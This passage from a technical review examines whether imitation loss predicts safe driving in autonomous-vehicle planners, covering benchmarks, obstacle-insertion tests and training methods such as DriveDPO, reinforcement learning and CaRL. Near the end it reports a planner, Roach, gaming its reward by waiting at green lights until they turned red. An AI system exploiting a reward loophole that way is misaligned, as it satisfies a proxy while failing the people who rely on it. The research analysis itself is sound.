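Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested each planner in the same scenes with and without a method they call endpoint-constrained optimisation (ECO). ECO smooths a planned path by moving its intermediate points, while keeping the last point and the car's most recent positions fixed. It minimises a weighted sum of three penalties, for abrupt changes in position and heading, for sharp turns, and for departing from the original plan. ECO uses no map and no information about other road users.

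Displacement error is a poor measure of smoothness. For example, a plan could have waypoints every 0.2 seconds that alternate between 10 cm ahead of the human's position and 10 cm behind it. The average error would be only 10 cm, but to follow the plan exactly, the car would have to switch between accelerating and braking at an extra 10 m/s², about twice what HUGSIM's limits allow.

The table shows results for two planners in 34 scenes from nuScenes. HD-Score is HUGSIM's overall score out of 100, which combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and the share of the route completed.

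| Planner | Change in average displacement error | Waypoints outside motion limits: before / after | HD-Score: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | −0.03 m | 44% / 0% | 23.1 / 39.6 |
| UniAD | +0.03 m | 16% / 0% | 27.8 / 37.3 |

UniAD's plans moved slightly further from the human's path, but its HD-Score rose by more than a third. The final displacement error could not change, because ECO keeps the endpoint. A team judging plans by displacement error would have had almost no reason to use ECO.

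Fewer collisions were not the main improvement in this experiment. On HUGSIM's full test set of 185 scenes, VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97, but its no-collision score rose only from 52 to 54. Across the five planners tested on that set, changes in the no-collision score ranged from a 6-point loss to a 3-point gain.

Results from AlpaSim, a second simulator whose overall score does not include comfort, also suggest that smoother plans can prevent some collisions. With ECO, the share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 18.0% to 15.2% for VaVAM and from 9.3% to 5.5% for another planner, DiffusionDrive. But VaVAM left the road slightly more often, in 29.7% of scenes instead of 28.0%.

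ECO helped most in HUGSIM's easy scenes, where VaVAM's score rose by 36.2 points, and added only 1.2 and 2.7 points at the two hardest levels. ECO smooths the planner's path but cannot add a missing stop, so a plan that ends inside a parked car still ends there after smoothing.

### Waymo's evidence that lower imitation loss brings better driving

The best evidence in favour of imitation loss comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained similar networks of different sizes on about 500,000 hours of driving. The networks receive five seconds of history and predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. As the researchers increased the computing power used in training, the imitation loss fell along a power law. As the loss fell, both accuracy on recordings and driving in closed-loop simulation improved.

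The networks in this study choose each small movement from a fixed list, and training raises the probability of the movement that actually followed instead of minimising displacement error. In the earlier example of the delivery van, such a network can give waiting and passing a probability of 0.5 each, whereas training on displacement error can favour a path halfway between the two. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between Waymo's results and nuPlan's.

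Waymo's *scaling laws in autonomous driving* (2025) uses an internal dataset, so other researchers cannot repeat the study on the same data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides some support from outside the company. Its imitation planners, tested in another simulator, GPUDrive, collided and left the road less often when trained on more scenes, although the improvement levelled off after about 20,000.

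Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and Driving Score on Bench2Drive. PDMS does not measure closeness to the human trajectory, so the result suggests that a better open-loop score can predict how well a planner drives, but it doesn't show that displacement error can. With only eight planners, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, though the correlation stays at or above 0.86 when any one planner is left out.

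SafeDrive fits the pattern worst. It has the best collision and on-road scores of the eight planners on NAVSIM, and it ranks third on PDMS but fifth on Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises as too slow. But they also say that the version of the rules they used for this comparison leaves slow driving out of the Driving Score and relaxes the time limit, so caution can explain much less of SafeDrive's low rank than they suggest.

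### Why the link can hold within a family and fail between families

Wang and colleagues summarise the closed-loop part of Waymo's results with the formula

$$\eta(C)=aC^{b}+K$$

Here $\eta$ is the rate of driving failures and $C$ is the computing power used in training. The exponent $b$ is negative, so failures become rarer as $C$ grows, but the rate never falls below $K$. The imitation loss also falls as $C$ grows, so within one family of networks, a lower loss goes with fewer failures.

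The values of $a$, $b$ and $K$ can differ between families, since they depend on the networks' inputs and how they learn. Suppose the networks in family A receive the car's past motion and those in family B do not. In family A, a small network has a loss of 0.30 and fails in 20% of scenes, and a large one has a loss of 0.25 and fails in 15%. In family B, a small network has a loss of 0.45 and fails in 8%, and a large one has a loss of 0.40 and fails in 6%. Within each family, the network with the lower loss drives better. But anyone who chooses the lowest loss overall will pick the large network from family A, which fails more than twice as often as the large one from family B.

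In this example, past motion lowers the loss without helping the network respond to obstacles. The loss was a good guide only while it fell because of more training. Giving PDM-Open past motion as an input made it match the human more closely but drive worse, so adding one input can be enough to make the loss misleading. ChauffeurNet's reversal happened when the training losses changed and the network's design stayed the same. "Family" therefore has to mean a fixed set of inputs and a fixed way of training.

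An experiment by Karnchanachari and colleagues suggests that, even for a single network, the size of a change in open-loop score is a poor guide to the size of the change in closed-loop score. They trained Urban Driver only on recordings from Las Vegas and tested it in four cities. The cities ranked in the same order on both scores: Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore. But between Las Vegas and Boston, the open-loop score fell from 0.91 to 0.57 (on a scale of 0 to 1), while the closed-loop score in non-reactive traffic fell only from 0.57 to 0.49.

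A team enlarging a network without changing its design can reasonably use imitation loss to track its progress, if the added data is varied enough. The inertia problem shows why variety matters, since it became more common as researchers added recordings from the same simulated town.

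## Rare scenes and inserted obstacles: tests of planners in 2026

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few obstacles that require a reaction, so some researchers have collected recordings of unusual situations. Others take recordings in which the road was clear and edit an obstacle into the car's path.

### Waymo's long-tail scenes and the Rater Feedback Score

Xu and colleagues built Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset from 4,021 recordings of rare situations, the most common of which involve intersections, pedestrians or foreign objects on the road. Because more than one response can be right, they also had people rate alternatives. In each recording, a labeller picks the moment of an important driving decision. A prediction network generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows these down to about a dozen. Raters then choose three, at least one of which must be good driving.

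Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more if a path has several faults. An unsafe path with no other fault can therefore score 8 points.

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) grades a planner by how close its path comes to one of the rated paths. For a rated path with $s$ points, the score at a given time is

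$$s\times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad d=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{across}}}{\tau_{\text{across}}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the two paths, measured along and across the direction of travel, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the tolerances are 4 m along and 1 m across after three seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m after five. At lower speeds they shrink to as little as half those values. The benchmark takes the best match among the three rated paths, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

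Like displacement error, RFS measures distance and does not check for collisions. Suppose raters gave 10 points to a path that starts at 5 m/s and stops 1.5 m short of a stationary car. The tolerance along the road is 2.75 m after three seconds and almost 5 m after five. A plan that stops 2 m farther on also scores 10, even though it would put the vehicle's front bumper half a metre inside the stationary car.

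The choice of frame may also favour planners that copy the car's past motion. Waymo instructs labellers to pick a frame in which the car has already started to respond, for example by braking, and its recent motion can show the planner that response.

Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between average displacement error (ADE) and RFS across 19 entries to Waymo's public leaderboard. WayNet, for example, had one of the lowest ADEs but a much lower RFS than most of the others.

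### FluidTest: does leaving the recorded path add danger?

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tested planners on 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset with a method they call FluidTest. Annotators see the planner's path and the recorded path in the same camera images and judge whether the planner's path poses any threat that the recorded one does not, or answer that they are not sure. AI agents then sort the threats into 32 types derived from California's driver handbook, and human reviewers settle the cases the agents leave open.

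Waymo's dataset mixes manual and automated driving, so some of the recorded paths may not come from a human driver, though they are usually described as the expert's.

Sun and colleagues tested three planners. Poutine builds on a model that processes images and text, RAP is a more conventional end-to-end planner, and VMA is the researchers' own. The last two columns give the percentage of scenes in which the plan added no threat of any type and the percentage in which it added no collision threat.

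| Planner | ADE over 5 s (m) | No added threat (%) | No added collision threat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 35 | 83 |
| VMA | 2.46 | 47 | 84 |
| RAP | 2.62 | 49 | 91 |

Poutine had the lowest error and added a threat in 65% of scenes. RAP had the highest error and added one in 51%.

Many of the 32 types have little to do with obstacles. They include preparing too late for a turn, changing lanes for no reason and driving very slowly on an empty road. Low-quality driving of this kind forms the largest group, which accounts for threats in 28% to 33% of scenes.

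The collision column is a closer measure of failure to avoid obstacles. It covers paths that would hit, or are clearly heading for, a fixed object, a stationary vehicle or a moving one. Poutine added such a threat in about 26 scenes, VMA in 24 and RAP in 14. Failing to yield to a pedestrian counts as a right-of-way threat instead. RAP did slightly worse than the other two on the study's measure of priority, so its advantage does not extend to every kind of danger to other road users.

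RFS was an even poorer guide to danger than displacement error. Sun and colleagues divided the plans into ten bins by RFS, and 40% of the plans in the highest bin still added a threat. If the bins are equal in size, that is about six of 15 plans. In one scene, the recorded vehicle stood still at an intersection for five seconds, but RAP's plan crept forward into the path of crossing traffic. The plan scored 10 because raters had given full marks to a path that did the same.

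### What three planners can establish

With only three planners, the rankings by error and by safety would be exact opposites one time in six by chance. The differences in error are also small. Poutine and VMA differ by 2 cm in average error but by 12 percentage points in the share of plans without an added threat. This suggests that small differences in error are a poor guide to safety, but it does not show that lower error makes a planner more dangerous. Sun and colleagues also had to reimplement Poutine because its code was not public, so the official version might do better or worse.

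Within a single planner's results, plans with larger errors tended to add more threats, especially when the researchers measured error over five seconds instead of three. The relationship was weaker across different planners. Displacement error can therefore help find one planner's worst plans, even if it is a poor way to choose between planners. The nuPlan and Waymo results suggest a similar difference between comparisons within a family of networks and comparisons across families.

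The labels depend partly on the annotators' training. Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and they agreed well with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two outsiders were less consistent. Sun and colleagues found that two of the researchers had also given noisier labels until they received more examples of what to count as a threat. The instructions asked annotators to include any plausible future risk, which helps explain the high totals.

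FluidTest also has no independent human baseline, because the recorded path is the reference and scores 100% by definition. Sun and colleagues interpret the planners' low scores as a large gap between AI and human driving, but a second careful driver in the same scenes might also add threats by this standard.

They also argue that their measure identifies scenes that are hard for any planner, because 73% of the scenes in which RAP added a threat were also a problem for Poutine. But Poutine had threats in 80 of the 151 scenes compared, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 53%. The worst tenth of scenes by displacement error had an overlap of 56%, when chance would produce about 11%. By this test, displacement error identifies shared hard cases better than the comparison suggests.

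### Adding pedestrians and debris to RAP's camera images

In a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers tested RAP's reactions more directly by editing jaywalking pedestrians into its camera images in 144 scenes. At 3 m/s, about a jogging pace, RAP planned to stop in time in 49% of scenes, although stopping was physically possible in all of them. At 7.5 m/s, it did so in 8%.

The students then changed RAP's input to indicate that the car was already braking at 2 m/s². At 3 m/s, the share of correct stops rose to 97%. They conclude that RAP can plan a stop but does not brake hard enough in response to the image alone. But a car at 3 m/s that keeps braking at 2 m/s² stops after 2.25 m whether or not anyone is in front of it. RAP may have been continuing the braking indicated in its input, as planners that rely on ego status do, without responding any more strongly to the pedestrian.

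For other obstacles, the students added the object, measured how far RAP's plan moved, and divided that distance by the car's speed. The plan moved more for large debris than for small. RAP sometimes steered around road blockages at low speed, but failed to react to them above 7.5 m/s. Stop signs, speed limits and school-zone signs had no more effect than a sign unrelated to traffic.

How far a plan shifts in response to a hazard is an imperfect measure of avoidance. In *ExceptionDrive* (2026), another benchmark that edits hazards into real scenes, some plans shift a long way but in the wrong direction, and others avoid the hazard with too little clearance.

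RAP likely brakes weakly because of its training data. The students found no emergency stops in 103,173 training scenes from nuPlan, and the hardest braking was 4.84 m/s². They estimate that jaywalkers and unguarded obstacles appear in fewer than 0.01% of training samples.

### The same scene with and without an obstacle

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, ran a larger test on six planners. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real scenes, on the path the recorded car went on to drive. They changed only the pixels showing the object and its shadow, so any difference between a planner's plans for the original and edited scenes should come from the object.

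The researchers graded both plans as if the object were there. The plan for the original scene shows what would happen if the planner ignored the object. The increase in safe plans when the planner can see the object therefore measures how much its reaction helps.

They placed each object where the car's front bumper would arrive 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. If a car travels at speed $v$ and would reach the object after $\tau$ seconds, the object is $v\tau$ away, and stopping in time requires a deceleration of

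$$\frac{v^2}{2v\tau}=\frac{v}{2\tau}$$

A car travelling at 10 m/s and two seconds from an obstacle needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² to stop in time, which is within the range of comfortable braking. If it is only half a second away, it needs to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

The table shows the percentage-point increase in safe plans across 3,228 NAVSIM scenes with two seconds to go. A safe plan stays on the road and causes no at-fault collision.

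| Planner | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The last four planners barely reacted, although they had trained on NAVSIM data. SimWAM has a PDMS of 91.9 on the ordinary NAVSIM test, close to the human drivers' 94.8. The two Alpamayo models, from NVIDIA, did better even though the NAVSIM images differed from the format they normally receive. On NVIDIA's own recordings, seeing a standing pedestrian increased Alpamayo 1.5's share of safe plans by 36 percentage points. This was the best result in the study, but 62% of the model's plans in that test were still unsafe.

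Inserted objects can look artificial, which might make planners less likely to respond. A standard object detector found 99.3% of them in the front-camera images, so they were at least recognisable. In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), researchers made the opposite edit, removing real pedestrians from 246 NAVSIM scenes. Depending on the planner, removing the pedestrian changed the plan more than an irrelevant edit (making the scene look like night) in only 4% to 23% of scenes. Many of those pedestrians required no reaction, but even where the car would otherwise have reached the pedestrian, the typical plan neither slowed down nor moved aside.

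A planner can also react to the wrong part of an obstacle. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that the planner of the same name avoided construction sites in the CARLA simulator by responding to the traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones, the planner ignored the large warning trailer that blocked the lane. *Fail2Drive* (2026) confirms the problem in closed loop, where the same planner swerved widely around a mailbox that was not in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone might.

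### Detecting an obstacle without braking for it

A planner that drives into an obstacle may have failed to detect it, or detected it but not changed its plan enough. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities for Alpamayo 1.5. They built pairs of scenes in CARLA that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of the plans ran into it.

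The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell whether a scene contained an obstacle from the planner's internal image features. The classifier was almost always right, even for obstacles 8 to 12 m away, where the planner produced colliding plans in every scene. The information was available inside the network but had too little effect on the plan.

To find out what did affect the plan, Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time from 120 real recordings. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. This is weak evidence of a fault, because no planner can accurately predict how far the car will travel without its speed. The scenes with obstacles are more informative. In one test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead sideways across the lane. The model's written reasoning then called for a stop in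 99% of cases, up from 10%, but the planned distance changed by less than half a metre.

Theodoridis and colleagues found a similar mismatch. When a scene contained an inserted pedestrian, the Alpamayo models usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but their plans rarely slowed the car enough.

The failure persisted when Alpamayo 1.5 could keep revising its plan. Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in 24 simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Front collisions rose from about a quarter of runs to about four-fifths, although gentle braking would have been enough to stop. In another 24 scenes, a car already in the recording stopped ahead, and the planner had to brake to avoid it. The planner slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13 of these scenes.

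When the researchers used the obstacle's exact position to steer the plan away from it, without retraining the network, all 13 of those collisions disappeared. The part of the network that generates paths can therefore produce a safe stop.

Ordinary recordings would not have revealed the problem. Cercola and colleagues also selected 273 moments from real driving with a stationary object ahead of the car, and only 2.5% of the plans ran into it. Most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required the planner to brake.

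In *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built GroundAct, a planner meant to connect detection and planning more closely. GroundAct refers to particular road users in its written reasoning, and a separate step corrects the plan if it would bring the car too close to them. In high-risk scenes, removing these references raised the collision rate by 4.5 percentage points, and replacing them with references to a similar but less relevant road user raised it by 3.2 points. The references clearly shape GroundAct's plans, but using the nearest road user instead raised the rate by only 1.4 points, and the researchers do not claim that their selection is safer than this simple rule. The experiment also provides little evidence about which parts of a scene influence planners that don't use such references.

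### Higher scores, weaker reactions

ReCogDrive and SimWAM are trained in stages, and their developers released a version from each stage. Theodoridis and colleagues tested these versions at speeds below 20 km/h, again with the obstacle two seconds away. The last two columns show how many percentage points the share of safe plans rises when the obstacle is visible.

| Planner and latest training stage | PDMS | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
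|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, general driving tasks | 84.1 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

At each stage, the PDMS rose and the reaction to obstacles weakened. It weakened most during ReCogDrive's imitation stage, but that stage also introduced a new component for generating paths, so imitation may not be the only cause.

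Brief extra training reversed much of this. The researchers trained the imitation version of ReCogDrive further on edited scenes in which the correct path stops 1 m before the obstacle, or brakes as hard as possible if the car cannot stop in time. To keep the planner from braking for every inserted object, they included an equal number of scenes with the object outside the car's path, as well as ordinary scenes. They updated only the component that generates the path.

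Averaged over all objects and distances, the increase in safe plans grew from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the PDMS barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0. The planner also braked for animals, which were not in the extra training. In real images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, where the researchers changed only the car's reported speed, the share of safe plans rose from 7% to 54%.

In the extra training, the planner still learned by imitating a target path, with no separate penalty for collisions. A shortage of examples of braking was evidently a large part of ReCogDrive's problem. But nearly half its plans in the real images were still unsafe, and the researchers did not test it in closed loop.

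### Evidence from public roads

These experiments all use recordings, edited images or simulators, and none draws on an official crash investigation. They show that several planners fail to respond to obstacles, but not whether this failure has caused a crash on a public road.

To trace a crash to this failure, investigators would need the planner's inputs and plan from the seconds before impact, and evidence that the system had detected the obstacle. Rerunning the planner without the obstacle would show whether the obstacle had affected the plan. Investigators would then have to connect the weak reaction to how developers trained or selected the planner, since a faulty sensor or late detection can lead to the same collision. Results for a research planner do not carry over directly to cars in service, which may use other software to check or replace the planner's output.

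## Training for safety as well as similarity: DriveDPO and reinforcement learning

The extra training that made ReCogDrive brake for more obstacles still taught it to copy a path. Other researchers have changed the training objective to penalize unsafe plans, even those close to the human driver's.

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that distance losses cannot tell safe human-like plans from unsafe ones. For example, these losses treat stopping too early and stopping too late equally, and during overtaking, a plan that strays only slightly from the human's path may clip another vehicle. The paper also criticises planners such as Hydra-MDP, which learn to predict several safety scores for each candidate path, because training improves each predicted score separately and affects the choice between paths only indirectly.

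### A target that mixes similarity with PDMS

DriveDPO chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 candidate paths. Shang and colleagues made the list by using k-means clustering to group similar human paths from NAVSIM's training set, then keeping one typical path from each group. The planner receives camera images, lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a route command. It gives every candidate a probability and picks the most probable one.

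In ordinary imitation, the target would depend only on the human's path. Here, each candidate $a_i$ gets two grades in each training scene. The first is its similarity to the human path $\hat a$, which falls exponentially with the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(a_i)=\frac{e^{-\lVert a_i-\hat a\rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert a_j-\hat a\rVert}}$$

The second is the PDMS that the candidate earns in NAVSIM's simulator, on a scale from 0 to 1. The target probability combines the logarithms of both:

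$$p(a_i)=\mathrm{Softmax}\big(0.1\,\log \mathrm{Sim}(a_i)+1.0\,\log \mathrm{PDMS}(a_i)\big)$$

The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each value and scales the results to add up to 1. Since adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, the target is proportional to

$$e^{-0.1\,\lVert a_i-\hat a\rVert}\times \mathrm{PDMS}(a_i)$$

A plan with a PDMS of 0.9 at a distance of 2 from the human's gets a weight of about 0.74, and one with the same PDMS at a distance of 6 gets 0.49. A plan that hits a pedestrian has a PDMS of 0, so its weight is 0 even at a distance of only 0.5.

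The penalty would be much weaker if the softmax used PDMS directly instead of its logarithm. A plan that scores 0 would still get about 37% as much probability as an equally human-like plan that scores 1, because $e^{0}/e^{1}\approx0.37$.

### Rejecting the unsafe plan closest to the human's

Shang and colleagues then trained the planner further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models that learns from pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. For each scene, they drew 1,024 candidates according to the planner's own probabilities. The preferred plan $a_w$ is the one with the highest target probability. The rejected plan $a_l$ is

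$$a_l=\arg\min_{a_i}\lVert a_i-\hat a\rVert_2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{PDMS}(a_i)<0.3$$

It is the plan closest to the human's among those with a very low PDMS. A car that safely stands still scores 7/12, or 0.58, despite making no progress, so plans that score below 0.3 have nearly always hit something or left the road.

The loss compares the planner's current probabilities, $\pi$, with those of a fixed reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

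$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred plan becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference copy.

The simplest way to build a pair would be to reject the plan with the lowest target probability. That plan tends to be both dangerous and unlike anything a human would do, so the planner can learn to avoid it without using the positions of obstacles. The unsafe plan closest to the human's might be the one in the stationary-car example that stops 1.6 m late and hits the car. That plan is nearly identical to the human's, so the planner has to use the other car's position to tell which is better.

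### Which part of the training helped

The table combines the two sets of ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a method) in *DriveDPO*. All scores are from NAVSIM and run from 0 to 100.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On road | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only (PDMS) | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both, as separate scores per candidate | 97.8 | 96.0 | 81.6 | 87.3 |
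| Both, in one target | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| As above, then DPO rejecting the lowest-ranked plan | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| As above, but rejecting the unsafe plan closest to the human's | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The full method scores 7.5 points higher than imitation alone. Most of the gain comes from staying on the road, where the score rose by 6.9 points. The score for avoiding collisions rose by only 0.9 points, but it had little room to improve, since imitation alone already scored 97.6.

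Training on rules alone made collisions more common. The rules-only planner lost 4.7 points for at-fault collisions, compared with 2.4 for the imitation planner, even though PDMS penalises collisions. Similarity to the human path therefore carries information about safety. Shang and colleagues say that the rules-only planner ignores human intent and drives aggressively, which fits its high progress score. Another possible reason is that PDMS gives nearly the same score to a plan that just misses a cyclist and one that leaves a comfortable gap. If the planner slightly misjudges the cyclist's position, only the first plan will cause a collision, and human drivers usually leave the gap.

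The evidence for the special choice of rejected plan is weaker. The PDMS rose from 89.3 to 90.0 with it, but *DriveDPO* gives only one result per version. Retrained copies of another planner on NAVSIM had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, so chance alone could produce a gap of 0.7. The choice was meant to teach the planner to distinguish safe plans from plans that are close to the human trajectory but crash. On this test, however, the collision score rose by only 0.1, and the improvement came mainly from keeping the car on the road.

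Two other planners show the same pattern. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) adds penalties to the imitation planner DiffusionDrive for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving abruptly. While driving, the planner also checks slightly altered versions of its plan against a map and its predictions of other road users' movements, and picks the safest. Out of 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, the number with a PDMS of 0 fell from 653 to 340. The number in which the car left the road fell from 448 to 154, which can account for nearly all of that improvement. The no-collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3.

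In the other case, ReCogDrive, the developers' published ablation shows that reinforcement learning raised the on-road score from 95.1 to 97.8 but left the no-collision score almost unchanged (98.3 before, 98.2 after). NAVSIM's test scenes are weighted towards bends rather than obstacles, so the benchmark may be a weak test of obstacle avoidance.

Shang and colleagues also tested DriveDPO in closed loop on Bench2Drive. Its Driving Score was 62.0, compared with 45.8 for UniAD and 59.9 for TCP, an older imitation planner. It completed 30.6% of routes without an infraction, compared with 30.0% for TCP. They did not run the imitation-only version on Bench2Drive, so it is unclear how much the safety training contributed to these results.

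### Two good paths with a bad average

*ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why imitation can produce unsafe plans. A network that minimises its average error may produce a path between two good ones, as in the example of the delivery van. The paper's example is a turn at an intersection, but the problem is easier to see with an obstacle.

Suppose a large box lies in the middle of a wide lane. In half of the recordings, the driver passes 2 m to the left of its centre, and in the other half 2 m to the right. The network cannot predict which, so it has to output one sideways position $x$. Its expected squared error is

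$$\tfrac12(x-2)^2+\tfrac12(x+2)^2=x^2+4$$

The expected error is lowest at $x=0$, where the car drives straight into the box. It is 4 there and 8 for passing the box on either side, so training favours the collision even though every driver in the training data avoided the box.

The result depends on the loss. With plain distance instead of squared distance, the expected error is 2 m for every position between the two human paths, so a path that hits the box scores the same as one that passes it. If 60% of the drivers went left, the expected error would be lowest on the left-hand path with plain distance, but 0.4 m left of the centre with squared distance, where the car would still hit the box.

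A planner can avoid this problem by assigning probabilities to several candidate paths. DriveDPO does this, so it can give high probabilities to the paths left and right of the box and a low one to the path through it. But its imitation-only version still lost almost 9 points for leaving the road, so averaging doesn't fully explain unsafe imitation.

ReCogDrive also has a way to avoid averaging different paths together. It generates paths by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so different starting points can lead to different paths. Li and colleagues do not test how much averaging remains. They report that after imitation training, the planner's paths were close to human ones but often led to collisions or left the road.

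They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and training makes the more rewarding ones more likely. ReCogDrive generates a group of plans for one scene, and NAVSIM's simulator gives each plan a PDMS, $r_i$. The training program compares each plan with the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If three plans score 0.9 and a fourth hits a car and scores 0, the safe plans each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the colliding plan gets −1.73. Training then makes the safe plans more probable and the colliding plan less probable. In the box example, going left and going right would both score well, and nothing would reward a path between the two. An added imitation term keeps the planner from moving too far from what it had already learned.

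Plans are compared only within a group, so if every plan in a group hits the obstacle, they all score 0 and the comparison doesn't steer the planner towards any other behaviour. The planner also gets little training in reacting if the road is clear in nearly every training scene. Either problem could contribute to the weaker reactions that Theodoridis and colleagues measured after ReCogDrive's reinforcement learning.

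### Waymo's combination of imitation and reward

Waymo had combined the two kinds of training several years earlier. ChauffeurNet's collision loss penalised overlaps in a fixed set of altered recordings. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo's researchers let the planner drive in simulation during training, so that it also learned from the situations its own mistakes led to. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises

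$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The first term is the total reward the planner receives from driving, with later rewards counting slightly less because $\gamma$ is below 1. The second is the probability that the planner assigns to the human's actions in the recordings, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

The reward covers only safety. It is 0 while the car stays at least 1 m from other vehicles and 1 m inside the road edge. It falls to −1 at contact with a vehicle. A separate penalty for leaving the road reaches −1 at the road edge and −2 a metre beyond it. A car that never moved could earn a nearly perfect reward, so the planner has to learn how to make progress and drive naturally from the human recordings. The reward has more influence in unfamiliar situations, where the recordings offer little guidance.

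The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second segments, 6.4 million of them for training. To find the hard segments, the researchers trained a separate network to predict whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash if it drove the segment again. They used this network to rank another 4 million segments and made test sets from the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%.

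A segment counted as a failure if the car touched another road user or left the road. On the hardest test set, BC-SAC had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone and about 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone. All the methods failed more often on harder segments, but BC-SAC's failure rate varied the least. Its standard deviation across difficulty levels was 0.37, compared with 1.29 for ordinary behaviour cloning and 0.78 for MGAIL, an imitation method that also trains in simulation.

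A test on ordinary segments would have hidden much of BC-SAC's advantage, because imitation did well in situations that were common in the recordings. Training on hard segments did not by itself make up for the missing penalty. Behaviour cloning did considerably worse when trained on only the hardest 1% than on all the data, whereas BC-SAC still performed well with the hardest 1%.

Reinforcement learning alone produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration. This agrees with DriveDPO's later result that rules work better when combined with human examples. The 38% figure counts both collisions and leaving the road, and the other road users only replayed their recorded movements, so it does not measure how well the planner would avoid obstacles in real traffic.

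### CaRL: reward for completing the route

By 2025, researchers could train competitive planners with no human driving to copy. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a small network entirely by reinforcement learning. It receives an accurate drawing of the scene from above, so it does not have to detect anything in camera images. At each step, its reward is

$$r_t=RC_t\times\prod p_t-T$$

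$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. The factors $p_t$ are 1 if the car follows softer rules, such as the speed limit, and lower if it breaks them. A collision ends the drive, and $T$ subtracts one more point. A car that hits a parked vehicle 40% of the way along the route therefore can't earn the remaining 60 points. The penalty doesn't depend on how a human would have driven.

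Jaeger and colleagues chose this reward because more elaborate ones have loopholes. Roach, an earlier planner for the CARLA simulator, earned points at every moment for matching a desired speed, position and direction. Matching the desired speed was a proxy for good driving, but at a red light that speed is zero, so a stationary car earns full marks for it. Lights in CARLA stay red much longer than green, and in some training runs the planner learned to wait at a green light until it turned red again. Most later stopped doing this, but the final planners still slowed down as they approached green lights.

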